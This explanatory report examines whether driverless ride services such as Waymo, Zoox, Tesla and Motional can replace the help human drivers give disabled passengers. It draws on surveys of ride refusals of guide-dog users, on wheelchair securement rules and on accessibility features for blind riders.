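# Whether autonomous vehicle services can serve disabled passengers without human drivers

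## Driverless ride services and the passengers in question

A driverless ride service, or robotaxi, sells rides in a car that drives itself with no employee on board. A blind woman with a guide dog can order one on her phone, get in with the dog and cross a city alone. Kelsey Brickl, a disability rights advocate from New York who uses a power wheelchair, cannot make such a trip. Her wheelchair weighs 388 pounds and does not fold or fit in a trunk, and she cannot move from it to a car seat, as Corbin Girnus reported in *As Waymo expands fleet, some wheelchair users will be left at curb* (2026).

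The car would drive both women equally well. They differ mostly in how much they need the work a human driver does while the car is stopped. Early publicity for self-driving cars overlooked that work. In 2012, Google released a video of its automated car taking Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, to a taco shop and a dry cleaner. Riggs and Pande (2021) mention the video in *Gaps and Opportunities in Accessibility Policy for Autonomous Vehicles* and point out that being unable to drive is only one of the barriers disabled travelers face. Many also have trouble getting into and out of a vehicle, including people who do not use wheelchairs.

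### The operators and their cars

Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is by far the largest operator in the United States. In *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, Stumpf (2026) put its fleet at roughly 4,000 cars in October and cited a Semafor report that the company wants five times as many within 14 months. Hubbard (2026) analyzed state regulator data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* and found that Waymo completed 1,528,823 rides in California in September, about 51,000 a day. In mid-November, Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported 13 operating areas in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, but a day later Potter reported 15 metro areas in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

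Those two articles reported that on November 11 California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars repeatedly drove into closed construction zones. The company then stopped freeway rides in every market. Rides on ordinary streets continue, so a long trip across Los Angeles or Phoenix is still possible but slower.

Most people know Waymo by its converted Jaguar electric cars. Its newer vehicle, the Ojai, is a four-seat minivan built with the Chinese-owned carmaker Zeekr. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Deploy Robotaxi Built With Zeekr to Expand Public Rides* (2026) described it as designed specifically for robotaxi use. Since August, any rider in San Francisco, Los Angeles or Phoenix may be assigned one (Washenko, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*, 2026).

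Zoox, an Amazon company, builds its vehicles without a steering wheel or driver's seat. In July it won the first US exemption that lets a company charge for rides in such a vehicle, with a cap of 2,500 cars a year (Popa, *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides*, 2026). Its paid service runs in Las Vegas. San Francisco has only an early-rider program, and in Santa Monica only employees, their families and their friends can ride (Hall, *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica*, 2026).

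Tesla has concentrated on Texas and Florida, where it faces fewer regulatory obstacles. It uses its Model Y and, in Austin and Dallas, the two-seat Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals (Kothari, *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*). The newest entrant is Hyundai's Motional, which began carrying Uber customers in Las Vegas on December 2 with nobody at the wheel. Riders matched with a Motional car can switch to a human driver, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Motional goes fully driverless on Uber in Las Vegas* (2026). For some disabled passengers, that option will matter more than the driverless car itself. Uber is also preparing a robotaxi with the carmaker Lucid and the software company Nuro. *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis* (Moon, 2026) reports that it was in driverless tests in San Francisco in late November and not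 yet open to the public.

| Operator | Vehicles | Where the public can ride | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Jaguar I-Pace; Ojai minivan (four seats) | 13 to 15 metro areas, among them San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin | Potter; Aguilar Prieto |
| Zoox | Four-seat cabin, no steering wheel | Las Vegas; early riders in San Francisco | Hall |
| Tesla | Model Y (five-seat SUV); Cybercab (two seats, no wheel or pedals) | Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston, San Antonio, Miami, Orlando, Tampa | Kothari |
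| Motional | Hyundai Ioniq 5 | Las Vegas, through Uber | Modern Robotics & A.I. |

In August, Nevada regulators approved fleets of up to 1,000 vehicles each for Waymo and Uber's subsidiary Aviari, and up to 5,000 for Tesla. Three of the vehicles in the table (the Ojai, the Zoox cabin and the Cybercab) are new designs, so a 2021 argument by Riggs and Pande is relevant to them. They wrote that designers of automated vehicles should start with access, because carmakers filled the roads decades before any law required it, and adding it afterward has been cumbersome and expensive. Tesla has said that it is developing a purpose-built wheelchair-accessible vehicle, but Corbin Girnus found no timeline for it.

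### Who is in the car and who is on the line

Companies and reporters use "driverless" loosely, but a passenger who needs help has to know exactly what it means. A safety driver is an employee who sits at the wheel, watches the road and takes over if the software fails. Tesla's cars in the San Francisco Bay Area carry one because of California's rules, and Motional's cars in Las Vegas carried one from March until the December launch. Although a safety driver's job is to monitor the driving, they could also load a wheelchair. An on-board attendant rides along to help passengers and does not drive.

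Remote support staff speak with passengers or help the vehicle from a distance, and the public figures mostly concern help for the vehicle. Waymo's remote team helped its cars 161,824 times in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about four times per 100 rides. Hubbard found that the rate per mile stayed flat from one quarter to the next, although nearly half the miles were now driven without passengers. These figures therefore measure how often the software needs help, but not how often passengers do or how long they wait for an answer.

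Every paid driverless ride still depends on remote staff. They can talk to the rider and often see her through a camera, but they cannot give physical help, such as picking up a dropped cane.

### The passengers

In its annual American Community Survey, the US Census Bureau asks households about serious difficulty with hearing, seeing, walking or climbing stairs, and concentrating, remembering or making decisions. It also asks about difficulty with dressing or bathing and with doing errands alone. In 2023 about 45 million people living outside institutions, a little over 13 percent, reported at least one of these difficulties. Roughly 21 million had trouble walking, 17 to 18 million had a cognitive difficulty, 12 million had trouble hearing and 8 million had trouble seeing, and many people reported more than one. Riggs and Pande give a higher total, more than 57 million or nearly one in five,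 from an older Census count with broader questions.

An operator cannot use either total to work out how many customers it will turn away, because the annual survey does not ask about wheelchairs. In the data that Riggs and Pande cite, disabled people aged 18 to 64 made an average of 2.6 trips a day, 28 percent fewer than the 3.6 made by others. Those data predate almost all driverless service. Disabled people would like to take some of the missing trips but cannot, though a count of trips cannot show what share.

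For an operator, what a person needs from the trip is more useful than the diagnosis.

An autonomous car does the driving for blind and low-vision riders, but they still need information to find the right car at a busy curb, locate its door, learn why it has stopped mid-trip, and work out which way the building is when they arrive. Riggs and Pande reproduce a checklist for automated vehicles by the Disability Rights Education & Defense Fund, a legal advocacy group. Its questions include how a blind rider will know that the car has arrived and whether the car could detect a dog or a cane.

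Many wheelchair users can transfer, which means moving from the wheelchair to a car seat, alone or with help. If the wheelchair is stowable, meaning it folds or comes apart, they can travel in an ordinary car as long as somebody puts the chair in the trunk and takes it out at the end of the trip. A human driver often does this. Someone riding alone in a driverless car has to stow the chair herself, and she can't reach the trunk once she is in the car seat. She may be able to pull a light folding chair into the cabin after her.

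Others have to stay in their wheelchairs during the ride. Brickl uses a Group 3 power wheelchair, Medicare's category for people with serious neurological, muscular or skeletal conditions, and riders who need one cannot simply borrow a lighter chair. She needs a wheelchair-accessible vehicle (WAV), which has a ramp or lift and which she can enter and ride in while seated in her chair. Once she is inside, she needs both securement and an occupant restraint, which people often confuse. Securement fastens the wheelchair to the vehicle so that it does not move in braking or a crash. The occupant restraint is the lap and shoulder belt that holds the person, who may be unprotected even when the chair is secured.

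People with cognitive, intellectual or psychiatric disabilities may have no trouble with the door or the seat, but some need a person to notice when they are about to get out at the wrong place, have panicked because the car stopped, or have not understood a recorded instruction. The checklist proposes that these riders be able to let someone else choose the destination and follow the trip by video and GPS. Research on these riders was the thinnest. Riggs and Pande went through a University of Michigan database of 66 studies, nearly all on conventional transit. They found plenty on wheelchairs and walking difficulties, little on cognitive disability, and nothing on how people with cognitive or developmental disabilities board or leave a vehicle.

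Deaf riders and riders who do not speak often lose little without a driver, because they can type their destination like anyone else. They have difficulty when something goes wrong during the ride and help comes as a voice from a loudspeaker. They need the same message as text and a way to reply without talking. The Michigan database contained no study of deaf riders at any of the four stages from booking to getting out.

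Other disabled people need a driver only for the driving. People with epilepsy are the obvious example, because they can lose their licenses over seizures but otherwise be able to use any car. Waymo's *From the road* (2026), which announced that the company's Dallas service was open to everyone, quotes the head of Epilepsy Foundation Texas calling the cars "a transformational step forward". His organization is a Waymo partner, but his point is sound for the trip itself. It does not cover what happens if a passenger has a seizure while alone in the car.

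These groups overlap. A man with cerebral palsy may use a power wheelchair and have speech that a stranger cannot understand over a poor connection. A service that accommodates only his wheelchair or only his speech still cannot carry him.

### What these riders use today

Disabled people who cannot drive already have several ways to travel, all with a human driver. City buses have ramps or lifts and a driver who can help fasten a wheelchair, but the rider has to reach the stop. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA) requires transit agencies to run paratransit for people whose disability prevents them from using regular buses and trains. Paratransit is a pre-booked service, usually shared, that takes riders from door to door or from curb to curb. The agency must cover trips that begin and end within three-quarters of a mile of its regular routes, during the hours those routes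 run, and it may charge up to twice the regular fare. Riders must first prove that they qualify. Because they generally book the day before, and the agency may move the pickup by as much as an hour from the requested time, paratransit suits a weekly clinic appointment better than a dinner that may run late.

Taxis and ride-hailing services such as Uber and Lyft, whose human drivers use their own cars, answer within minutes, but few of the cars have ramps. Uber runs a network of wheelchair-accessible vehicles in several large American cities, which Brickl counts in its favor. In Las Vegas, one private company quoted her hotel's concierge $373 each way between the airport and the Strip. Another wanted $254 one way and took wheelchairs only up to 300 pounds. She and her husband finally booked a suite at a different hotel because it let them add a $1,000 arrival package that included transport.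 A human driver does not guarantee a ride, and a driverless service should be compared with the poor service that passengers like Brickl get now.

### The tasks to replace

The Santa Clara Valley Transportation Authority in California, while planning an accessible automated shuttle, divided a trip into seven stages: booking, getting to the pickup point, waiting, boarding, riding, getting out, and reaching the final destination. In its list of features, which Riggs and Pande reprint, machines do only some of the driver's work. The ramp extends at the press of a button, and an interlock keeps the shuttle from moving until the ramp is back in. Recorded announcements tell riders when the doors open and which stop is next. A safety attendant still fastens the wheelchair by hand.

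For each stage, we therefore need to determine which of the driver's tasks a driverless service has to replace, for which riders, and with what. The possible replacements are equipment built into the vehicle, software in the app and the cabin, and remote support. Where none of these is enough, a person has to be there, either as an on-board attendant or as the driver of a substitute service, meaning a human-driven accessible vehicle that the operator sends instead, as Waymo does in some cities. The woman with the guide dog needs help finding the right car and, at her destination, the right door. Brickl first needs a ramp that can carry 388 pounds plus her own weight.

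## What human drivers do for disabled passengers, and how often they fail to

The closest thing paratransit drivers have to a job description is an appendix to a federal regulation, *49 CFR Part 37*. In 2015 the U.S. Department of Transportation told public transit agencies to make reasonable modifications to their policies when a disabled rider needs them, and it added the appendix to give its view of 27 example requests from riders. For instance, an agency should agree if a blind rider asks to take the driver's arm across an icy path, but it may decline if she asks the driver to look after her dog.

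According to the Federal Register (2015), an agency can turn down a request that would endanger others, change the basic nature of the service, or go beyond what the rider needs to use it. Drivers also do not have to leave the vehicle unattended or out of sight for long.

Taxi drivers have far fewer duties. According to the Pacific ADA Center's *Private ground transportation rights for people with disabilities*, they may not refuse a person who can use a taxi, refuse a service animal, refuse to help stow a mobility device, or charge more for carrying the person or the equipment. The Justice Department (2026) holds ride-hailing companies to similar duties and sued Lyft over them in November. Any other help depends on company policy or the driver's goodwill. Nonprofit Quarterly quotes Uber's policy that drivers "are expected to accommodate riders using walkers, canes, folding wheelchairs".

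### From booking to the building's door

Drivers have little to do with booking, but a paratransit rider may ask for a call about five minutes before the van arrives, and the department says agencies should generally agree. Ride-hailing apps send every customer a similar alert. In early 2018, Simek, Sener and Moran surveyed 192 blind adults for *An Evaluation of the Safety Perceptions of Transportation Network Companies*. Of those who had recently used ride-hailing, 85 percent said the alert made them feel safer.

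At the curb, the driver has to find the passenger. He can recognize a white cane or a dog's harness from across the street, call out a name, or pull past a parked truck to make room for a ramp. Paratransit riders can choose which entrance of a hospital or mall the van goes to. Blind riders have the most trouble with ride-hailing at this step. Among recent users, the most common reason for feeling unsafe was that driver and passenger had difficulty recognizing each other.

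The department expects paratransit drivers to assist riders between the building and the vehicle by helping to push a wheelchair up a sloping driveway, getting a rider around snowdrifts and opening the building's outer door. Even a curb-to-curb service must help riders beyond the curb if they cannot use it otherwise.

Federal rules cover boarding and securement most closely. Transit staff must help with ramps, lifts and securement when a rider needs it, even if they have to leave their seats. In an ordinary car, the driver folds the wheelchair and puts it in the trunk. A rider whose artificial leg does not bend may need the front seat. Except in an emergency, drivers do not have to lift anyone out of a wheelchair. The department's reasons are the passenger's safety, dignity and privacy.

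Few rules apply once the vehicle is moving. A passenger with diabetes may eat or inject insulin on board, but the driver does not have to give medical help. None of the 27 examples covers telling a blind rider why the van has stopped or calming a passenger who panics. When construction blocks the road, a considerate driver explains the problem, suggests another corner and checks that the passenger has understood. If a rider wants to stop at a pharmacy on the way home, the agency may let the driver wait but does not have to.

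Getting out mostly reverses the boarding steps, but somebody should also check for cyclists and confirm that it is the right building. A paratransit driver should generally walk a rider to the entrance on request, but does not have to go inside. The agency also does not have to let the driver stay with a passenger who cannot safely be alone.

In the table below, "law" means that federal rules require the help or that the Department of Transportation says agencies should generally give it on request. "Policy" means a company or agency has chosen to provide it, and "courtesy" means the driver decides whether to help.

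| Stage | Driver's task | Mainly for | Kind of task | Paratransit | Taxi or ride-hailing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking | Give notice of arrival | Blind riders; people slow to reach the curb | Perceptual | Law | Policy (app alert) |
| Meeting | Spot the rider and make contact | Blind and cognitively disabled riders | Perceptual | Policy or courtesy | Courtesy |
| Meeting | Stop at the right entrance, clear of obstacles | Wheelchair users; blind riders | Judgment | Law | Courtesy |
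| Reaching the car | Offer an arm; push a wheelchair up a slope | Blind riders; wheelchair users | Physical | Law | Courtesy |
| Boarding | Put out the ramp or work the lift | Riders who stay in their wheelchairs | Physical | Law | Law, if the vehicle has one |
| Boarding | Stow a folding wheelchair or walker, and return it | Riders who transfer | Physical | Seldom needed | Law; also Uber policy |
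| Boarding | Steady a rider during a transfer | Riders who transfer | Physical | Courtesy | Courtesy |
| Fastening | Secure the wheelchair and help with the occupant restraint | Riders who stay in their wheelchairs | Physical | Law | Law, if the vehicle has the equipment |
| Riding | Describe the location and any delay | Blind riders | Perceptual | Courtesy | Courtesy |
| Riding | Notice illness, panic or confusion, and act on it | Cognitively disabled riders; people with seizures | Judgment | Courtesy | Courtesy |
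| Unplanned stop | Explain, reassure, agree on a new plan | Cognitively disabled and blind riders | Judgment | Courtesy | Courtesy |
| Getting out | Check that the place is safe and is the right one | Blind and cognitively disabled riders | Perceptual and judgment | Law for avoiding obstacles; otherwise courtesy | Courtesy |
| Reaching the entrance | Walk the rider to the door and open it | Blind riders; wheelchair users; frail riders | Physical | Law | Courtesy |
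| Reaching the entrance | Wait until someone meets the rider | Cognitively disabled riders | Judgment | Courtesy | Courtesy |

The table shows at least one legal duty for most of the physical tasks, while most of the noticing and judgment is courtesy. One likely reason is that it is easier for an inspector to check whether a driver put out a ramp than whether he was paying attention. Most of the legal duties also begin with a request, and someone who is lost or confused may not know to make one. An operator that replaced only the tasks marked "law" would therefore leave out most of what cognitively disabled passengers get from a good driver.

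The law also requires drivers to let guide dogs into the car. The table leaves out this duty because it requires no action from the driver. Blind riders accuse drivers of breaking it more often than any other duty.

### Paratransit, taxi and ride-hailing drivers compared

Paratransit drivers are supposed to give the most help. People in Simek and colleagues' survey who had used paratransit in the previous 60 days gave it an average safety score of 4.56, close behind the 4.69 for riding as a passenger in a private car. Ride-hailing was a close third. Well-trained drivers were the most common reason for feeling safe on paratransit, and poorly trained drivers were the most common reason for feeling unsafe.

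Getting this help takes riders extra time. Claire Stanley, an advocacy director at the American Council of the Blind who travels with a guide dog, told NOTUS for *D.C.'s Disabled Residents Have Dismal Transit Options. Would Waymo Help?* that a 20-minute trip can take an hour when other passengers share the van. Kelly Mack, who uses a wheelchair, said she and her husband once went to the airport a full day before an early flight because the paratransit service could not guarantee an accessible vehicle.

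Washington, D.C., requires taxi companies to make 20 percent of their fleets wheelchair-accessible. The head of its for-hire vehicle department told NOTUS that taxis provide about 96 percent of the city's wheelchair-accessible rides. That came to more than 166,000 rides in 2025. But taxis are expensive. In Simek and colleagues' survey, 83 percent of people who had not recently taken a taxi or limousine gave cost as the main reason, compared with 41 percent for ride-hailing.

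Ride-hailing drivers owe the least help beyond the car itself, but their service is convenient, and blind people use it a lot. Seventy-eight percent of recent users told Simek and colleagues they were more likely to make health care trips since they started using it, and the same share said this about going out for dinner or drinks. Private transportation companies must train staff to operate equipment safely, assist people respectfully, and understand that different disabilities call for different help. The National Federation of the Blind's *United States Department of Justice Sues Uber for $125 Million* reports the government's allegation that Uber did not train its drivers adequately. Uber denies the government's allegations.

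Blind riders also get information from talking to a driver. Guide Dogs for the Blind's *Rideshare Survey Report* summarizes a 2019 study by Brewer and Kameswaran, which found that blind and low-vision people judge how much to trust a ride partly by their interactions with the driver. Simek and colleagues review French research that found some blind travelers preferred the bus to the train because they could speak to the driver. No rule requires this conversation and few sighted passengers would miss it, but a short exchange tells a blind passenger that she is in the right car and that somebody knows where she is going.

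### How often drivers refuse

Brady, Grevstad and colleagues surveyed blind and low-vision people online in 2023 and 2024 for *Transportation, Ride-hailing, and Discrimination Among the Blind and Low-Vision Community* (2026). According to *Robotaxis could be revolutionary for blind people* (Kagan-Kans, 2026), 73 percent of ride-hailing users with guide dogs in the survey had experienced dropped trips, as had nearly half of those who used a cane or a sighted guide.

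Some part of the 73 percent must have causes other than discrimination. Ride-hailing drivers also cancel on sighted customers, and a driver may leave because he could not find a blind rider. The gap of about 25 percentage points between guide-dog users and cane users is better evidence of the effect of having a dog, but the cane users' figure may also include discrimination. Gallegos (2024), in *Uber and Self-Identification*, wrote to fellow guide-dog users that drivers were beginning to refuse blind people in general.

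Other surveys asked directly about refusals. Based on Simek and colleagues' percentages, about 69 percent of recent ride-hailing users with a service animal had been refused by a driver because of it, though that group had only around 40 people. Guide Dogs for the Blind surveyed 185 of its graduates in the United States and Canada in early 2023, and 83 percent reported refusals. The Seeing Eye's *Public Access Barriers for Guide Dog Teams* (2024) reports a survey of more than 500 guide-dog handlers from later in 2023. About 80 percent of those who used ride-hailing had been refused at least once because of the dog.

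All of these respondents chose to take part, and people with a bad experience have more reason to answer, so the true share may be lower. Simek and colleagues say their results cannot be generalized to all blind people. Still, refusals are unlikely to be rare, because several organizations that recruited in different ways over six years found shares between 69 and 83 percent.

These figures count people who have ever been refused, so they do not give the chance of being refused on any given ride. The Seeing Eye came closest to measuring that chance. About 40 percent of its ride-hailing users said that drivers refused them at least a quarter of the time. For somebody who makes one round trip a week, that is at least one refusal every two weeks. Olivia Norman, a guide-dog user who testified at a Washington hearing in July, put her rate at around 50 percent. One of the Guide Dogs for the Blind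 respondents estimated 20 percent. These are recollections, and people remember refusals better than uneventful rides. Uber's and Lyft's trip records would give a more reliable rate.

Drivers often say nothing when they refuse a passenger. Eighty percent of The Seeing Eye's respondents had experienced a driver leaving and canceling without a word. Stanley told Kagan-Kans that she could tell a car had passed her without stopping, and then the app announced that it was looking for a new driver. Alex Hernandez, a blind man from Santa Rosa, California, said in The Star's *People with blindness and their allies rally outside Uber and Lyft* (2024) that drivers who refused him had nearly run him over a couple of times as they sped off.

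Riders change how they travel as a result. More than half of The Seeing Eye's US respondents sometimes leave their dogs at home, even though they rely on them to get around safely after the ride. In the Guide Dogs for the Blind survey, 46 percent described anxiety, humiliation or similar effects, and 27 percent said they went out less. One rider allows time for at least one refusal before every appointment. Another takes screenshots of each driver's details in case they need to file a complaint. Gallegos points out that a rider who cannot see the car that left still has to gather this evidence, file the complaint and order a new car.

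Warning drivers about service animals in advance has not ended refusals. Both Uber and Lyft now let riders identify themselves as service-animal users, but the government alleged in its suit against Uber that the feature had little or no effect. One Guide Dogs for the Blind respondent texts every driver about the dog, and almost every time the driver cancels before arriving.

There is less evidence about refusals of wheelchair users, and it is harder to interpret because many requests fail when no suitable vehicle is available. As of 2023, about half of wheelchair users' ride-hailing requests went unanswered, according to Nonprofit Quarterly. Refusals are easier to interpret when the wheelchair is collapsible. The National Federation of the Blind describes two people in the Uber suit, a seven-year-old boy and a medical physicist named Kingsly Joseph, whose drivers said a collapsible wheelchair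 would not fit even when the car was obviously big enough.

Over 90 percent of The Seeing Eye's respondents had also ridden with courteous drivers who gave great service. The same rider may therefore get one driver who walks her to the door and another who doesn't stop for her.

### Whether removing the driver removes refusals

The argument for driverless service as a remedy is that there is no driver to object to the dog. Stanley told Kagan-Kans that in a robotaxi her dog naps on the floor in the back, as it would in any other car. Passengers also avoid milder mistreatment, such as complaints about the dog, which more than half of The Seeing Eye's respondents had experienced during a ride. Anna Zivarts, a low-vision writer, expected to hate her first robotaxi ride but was moved by not having to explain herself to a stranger.

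The argument that removing the driver prevents ride refusals is largely right for guide-dog users. The evidence is limited to testimony and the fact that no driver is there to refuse the ride, but the driver's absence accounts for most of the benefit. Better enforcement against human drivers could in principle also prevent refusals. But Danielsen (2024), in *Neither Dog nor Cane nor Blindness Should Deprive Us of a Ride*, writes that passing a law is different from enforcing it, and the survey figures date from more than 30 years after the ADA.

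Removing the driver does not end every harm in the complaints, because the company causes some of them. In the Lyft suit, the government alleges that the company charged cancellation fees to passengers it had unlawfully denied service. A driverless operator could make the same billing mistake if its car left without a blind passenger standing a few yards away. Detours can also happen without a driver trying to run up the fare. In *Navigating Toward AI* (Heydarian, Whistler and Silverman, 2026), one rider said a Waymo took 45 minutes to make a 25-minute trip home.

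Removing the driver makes travel harder for someone who cannot load her folding wheelchair alone. Suppose that half of all drivers refuse her, independently of one another. The refusals are illegal and degrading, but she will still get a ride after two requests on average. She cannot use a driverless car at all if nobody is there to lift the chair. She avoids the insult of a driver's refusal, but the operator may never record one either, because she has no reason to book. Riders like Kelsey Brickl, whose wheelchairs do not fold, are in the same position.

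Heydarian and colleagues surveyed 1,735 US adults for the American Foundation for the Blind between July and October 2025, and their results are consistent with this. Only 9 of the 159 respondents with physical disabilities (6 percent) had ever ridden in an autonomous vehicle, compared with 11 percent of those without disabilities. They think the likely reason is that many people with physical disabilities cannot get into the vehicles. Where people lived could also explain part of this small difference, since few cities had the service.

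Blind riders also lose some help without a driver, although far more of them can use the cars. Of the 35 blind and low-vision people in the survey who had ridden in an autonomous vehicle, 49 percent called it fully accessible, against 75 percent of sighted riders. They had trouble finding the car and getting out at a safe place. One had ended up far from the destination "more times than I can count", and reporting it had changed nothing. The sample is small, and 41 percent of all the riders surveyed had been in a self-driving Tesla, which in 2025 usually had a person in the driver's seat. Despite the problems, 47 percent of blind and low-vision respondents called developing these vehicles extremely important, compared with 12 percent of sighted people. Many blind people evidently accept worse help at the curb in exchange for a car that will take them.

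That trade makes sense for guide-dog users because they mostly need a driver to see for them, and a phone or loudspeaker might supply some of that information. Wheelchair users often need a driver's physical help. Cognitively disabled passengers may lose the driver's judgment, which neither the law nor most company policies promised them. They are also the least likely of the three groups to appear in these figures, since the surveys of refusals all recruited blind people or guide-dog handlers.

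To fix a mistake, Uber has to change the behavior of a great many individual drivers, while a robotaxi company can correct a bad drop-off point for its whole fleet at once. But if the company doesn't correct it, the fault remains for every rider. Aboulafia (2025), in *DOJ's Lawsuit Against Uber Illustrates the Limits of Tech Innovation for Accessibility*, argues from her own experience as a disabled rider that such services help but cannot substitute for enforcement and public transit. Her warning applies to a company that assumes its service is accessible because it has no prejudiced drivers.

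What a passenger needs can also change within a day. One of the Department of Transportation's 27 examples is a dialysis patient who can wait at the curb on the way to treatment but is too weak to reach her own door afterward. A paratransit driver should generally help her on the way back, even if nobody arranged it in advance. A driverless car could take her to the clinic, but she would need someone to help her to her door when she got home.

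## Finding, entering and leaving a driverless car without sight

In a driverless car, maps, sounds and recorded speech on a blind passenger's phone replace much of what a driver would do by looking and talking, and she can call a support agent about the rest. The help page *Accessibility features* lists the aids offered by Waymo, the largest service, from directions to the car to announcements during the ride.

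### Booking and the walk to the car

Blind people use a smartphone with a screen reader, which speaks the name of each button as a finger moves over it. Waymo's app works with the screen readers on ordinary phones, so a blind rider can enter an address and order a car without help.

Choosing exactly where the car will stop is harder. In its 2024 instructions, Waymo offered riders some alternative spots or a map they could drag and zoom, and suggested trying the satellite view. A screen reader can read out a list of spots, but placing a point on a satellite photo requires sight. In the American Foundation for the Blind's survey, run by Heydarian and colleagues, one blind or low-vision rider said that without the map pin the car stopped somewhere that "may or may not be near my actual destination".

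Riders can now also move the pickup or drop-off point in real time, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with California's utilities regulator. To avoid a bad spot this way, a blind rider would first need someone to tell her about a problem that a sighted rider could see.

Waymo's most useful setting before the trip is probably "Minimize walking time", which makes the car pull up on the rider's side of the street. Without it, the rider may have to cross the road to reach the car, whereas a human driver could turn around or come over and offer an arm. Riders have to switch the setting on before they book, and Waymo warns that they may still have to walk for a few minutes.

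The app's "Find my car" button gives turn-by-turn walking directions by screen, voice and vibration. According to Waymo (2022), the route takes account of sidewalks and crosswalks. The company found that these directions become less useful near the car because they are not precise enough to lead a rider to a particular spot, so it added a compass that gives the car's direction and distance. A blind rider still has to get past whatever stands between her and the car, and the compass doesn't lead her around a planter or a row of parked scooters. Her cane or guide dog can, but that takes one hand, and the phone takes the other unless she wears an earpiece.

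Riders also have little time to reach the car. Under the 2024 instructions, it waited up to five minutes and might have to move if it was blocking a busy road, and a rider who missed it could be charged a fee. If the car moves 50 yards, a sighted rider can spot it, but a blind rider may have almost reached it when the directions change, and there is no driver to see her coming and wait. She can call a support agent for help finding the car. Waymo could, at little cost, give a longer countdown to riders who ask for one.

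Researchers have tried to improve this part of the trip. *The Autonomous Vehicle Assistant (AVA)*, by Perry, Freund and colleagues, describes a phone app that uses computer vision and other methods to guide blind people to the car. They surveyed 90 people before designing it and tested it on a walk with 10. *Accessible maps for the future of inclusive ridesharing* (2024) reports a test in which 12 blind and low-vision people used a phone map designed to let them follow the approaching car without sight, in case it stops somewhere unexpected. Motional has tried devices that also told blind participants about curbs and landscaping on the way to its car. A compass doesn't provide that information, which drivers routinely give when they walk over to meet a passenger.

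### The right car and the right door

Waymo's Jaguars display two colored letters on the roof, which the rider chooses in the app. Totally blind riders can't use them, but some legally blind riders with useful sight may be able to make out a bright letter from a few feet away. *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments* (Colley, Aescht and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found about 80 percent of legally blind Americans have some useful sight.

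Other riders can make the car play a sound to help them find it. At first the only sound was the horn, and riders told Waymo that they didn't like drawing attention to themselves or annoying the neighbors. Waymo then added a melody of high piano notes and bells, which carried farther and was easier to pick out. Riders can now choose either sound. It also helps them distinguish their car from others, unless another rider nearby presses the button at the same moment.

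Identifying the right car matters more in a driverless fleet than in ordinary ride-hailing because several cars of the same make, model and color may be waiting together. For *Dude, Where's My (Autonomous) Car?*, Fink, Brown and colleagues (2025) surveyed 202 blind and low-vision people and interviewed 12. When finding the car, participants prioritized knowing its make and model and how to find the correct vehicle. An Uber rider can ask a bystander whether there is a gray Toyota at the curb. Outside an airport terminal, there may be five white driverless Jaguars, and a bystander would have to read the letters on the roofs to tell them apart.

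The melody only helps passengers who know about it. One blind or low-vision person in the Foundation's survey wished for "an auditory cue to find the vehicle". Waymo had offered one for about three years by then, so this person had either ridden with another company or never found the button, which is inside "Find my car". A human driver can call out a passenger's name without the passenger having to find a feature first.

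When a blind rider reaches the car, she unlocks it in the app and feels along the side for the door. The Jaguar's handles lie flush with the body when it is locked, so she can feel little until they come out. The car's sound may have led her to the front fender or, if the car has stopped beside a row of parked vehicles, into the road. A driver would tell her that the back door is a few feet to her left, or open it for her.

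Waymo (2026) says its newer minivan has embedded braille, screen-reader compatibility and a seat handle to hold when getting in or out. Many blind people do not read braille, particularly those who lost their sight late in life, and braille readers must first find the label. The handle may help more people, including older riders who see well but are unsteady.

### Settling a guide dog

Waymo accepts service animals. A guide dog can steer its handler around obstacles on the walk to the car and, with training, find a car door, but it cannot tell which of several cars the handler ordered.

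The boarding procedure suits a rider with a guide dog quite well. According to Waymo's *Hailing your trip* (2024), the waiting countdown stops once she opens the door, which gives her time to load her things, settle the dog on the floor, check that its tail is clear and close the door. The car sets off only after she has pressed "Start ride", so it can't pull away while the dog is half in. If she takes a long time, a support agent calls the car.

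A driver might still have moved the front seat forward to make room, or noticed that the leash was caught in the door. The dog also has no seat belt. Waymo's *Fully autonomous FAQs* warn that passengers may notice more sudden braking than they are used to, and one person in the Foundation's survey described a car that occasionally slammed on the brakes for no apparent reason. A blind handler can't see a stop coming in time to brace the dog. The dog is safer lying on the floor against the back of the front seat than on the rear seat.

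### What the rider hears on the way

Waymo lets riders choose between "Reduced", standard and "Descriptive" (full narration) announcements. Colley and colleagues compared three levels of narration in an online study of 35 people, 12 of whom had visual impairments ranging from moderate to total blindness. Each participant went through three six-minute videos of the same simulated ride from a passenger's seat. The sparsest version had little more than sounds for events such as starting and stopping. The middle one added spoken information about the route and the car's maneuvers, including the reasons for delays, such as a closed road or an accident ahead. The fullest added landmarks and a description of the surroundings on arrival.

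Average trust was 3.10 out of 5 with the least detailed version, 3.97 with the middle one and 3.94 with the most detailed. Visually impaired participants rated the most detailed version less practical than the middle one. The researchers conclude that the middle version gives listeners enough information.

An operator should be careful with that conclusion, because the fullest version combined descriptions of landmarks with descriptions of the surroundings on arrival. A blind passenger doesn't need to hear about a statue of Albert Einstein, but she needs to know that there is a truck in front of the car and a bench by the door. One participant wanted to switch off "the sightseeing stuff", while a blind participant specifically praised the arrival description. If Waymo or Zoox trimmed its announcements to match the averages, it might cut the part blind riders need most. A better design would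 make landmarks optional and describe the surroundings on arrival at every level of detail. The study also had only 12 visually impaired participants, who sat at a computer and never had to get out of a car.

Those 12 people gave their highest usefulness rating, 4.42 out of 5, to information about unforeseen events. When a car stops mid-block for a fire engine, sighted passengers can see why. Waymo's minivan has a voice assistant based on Google's Gemini, but according to Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026), it has no access to real-time driving data. It can find a coffee shop or request a pullover, but it can't explain why the car has stopped. A rider who can't see the cause has to rely on the announcements or call support.

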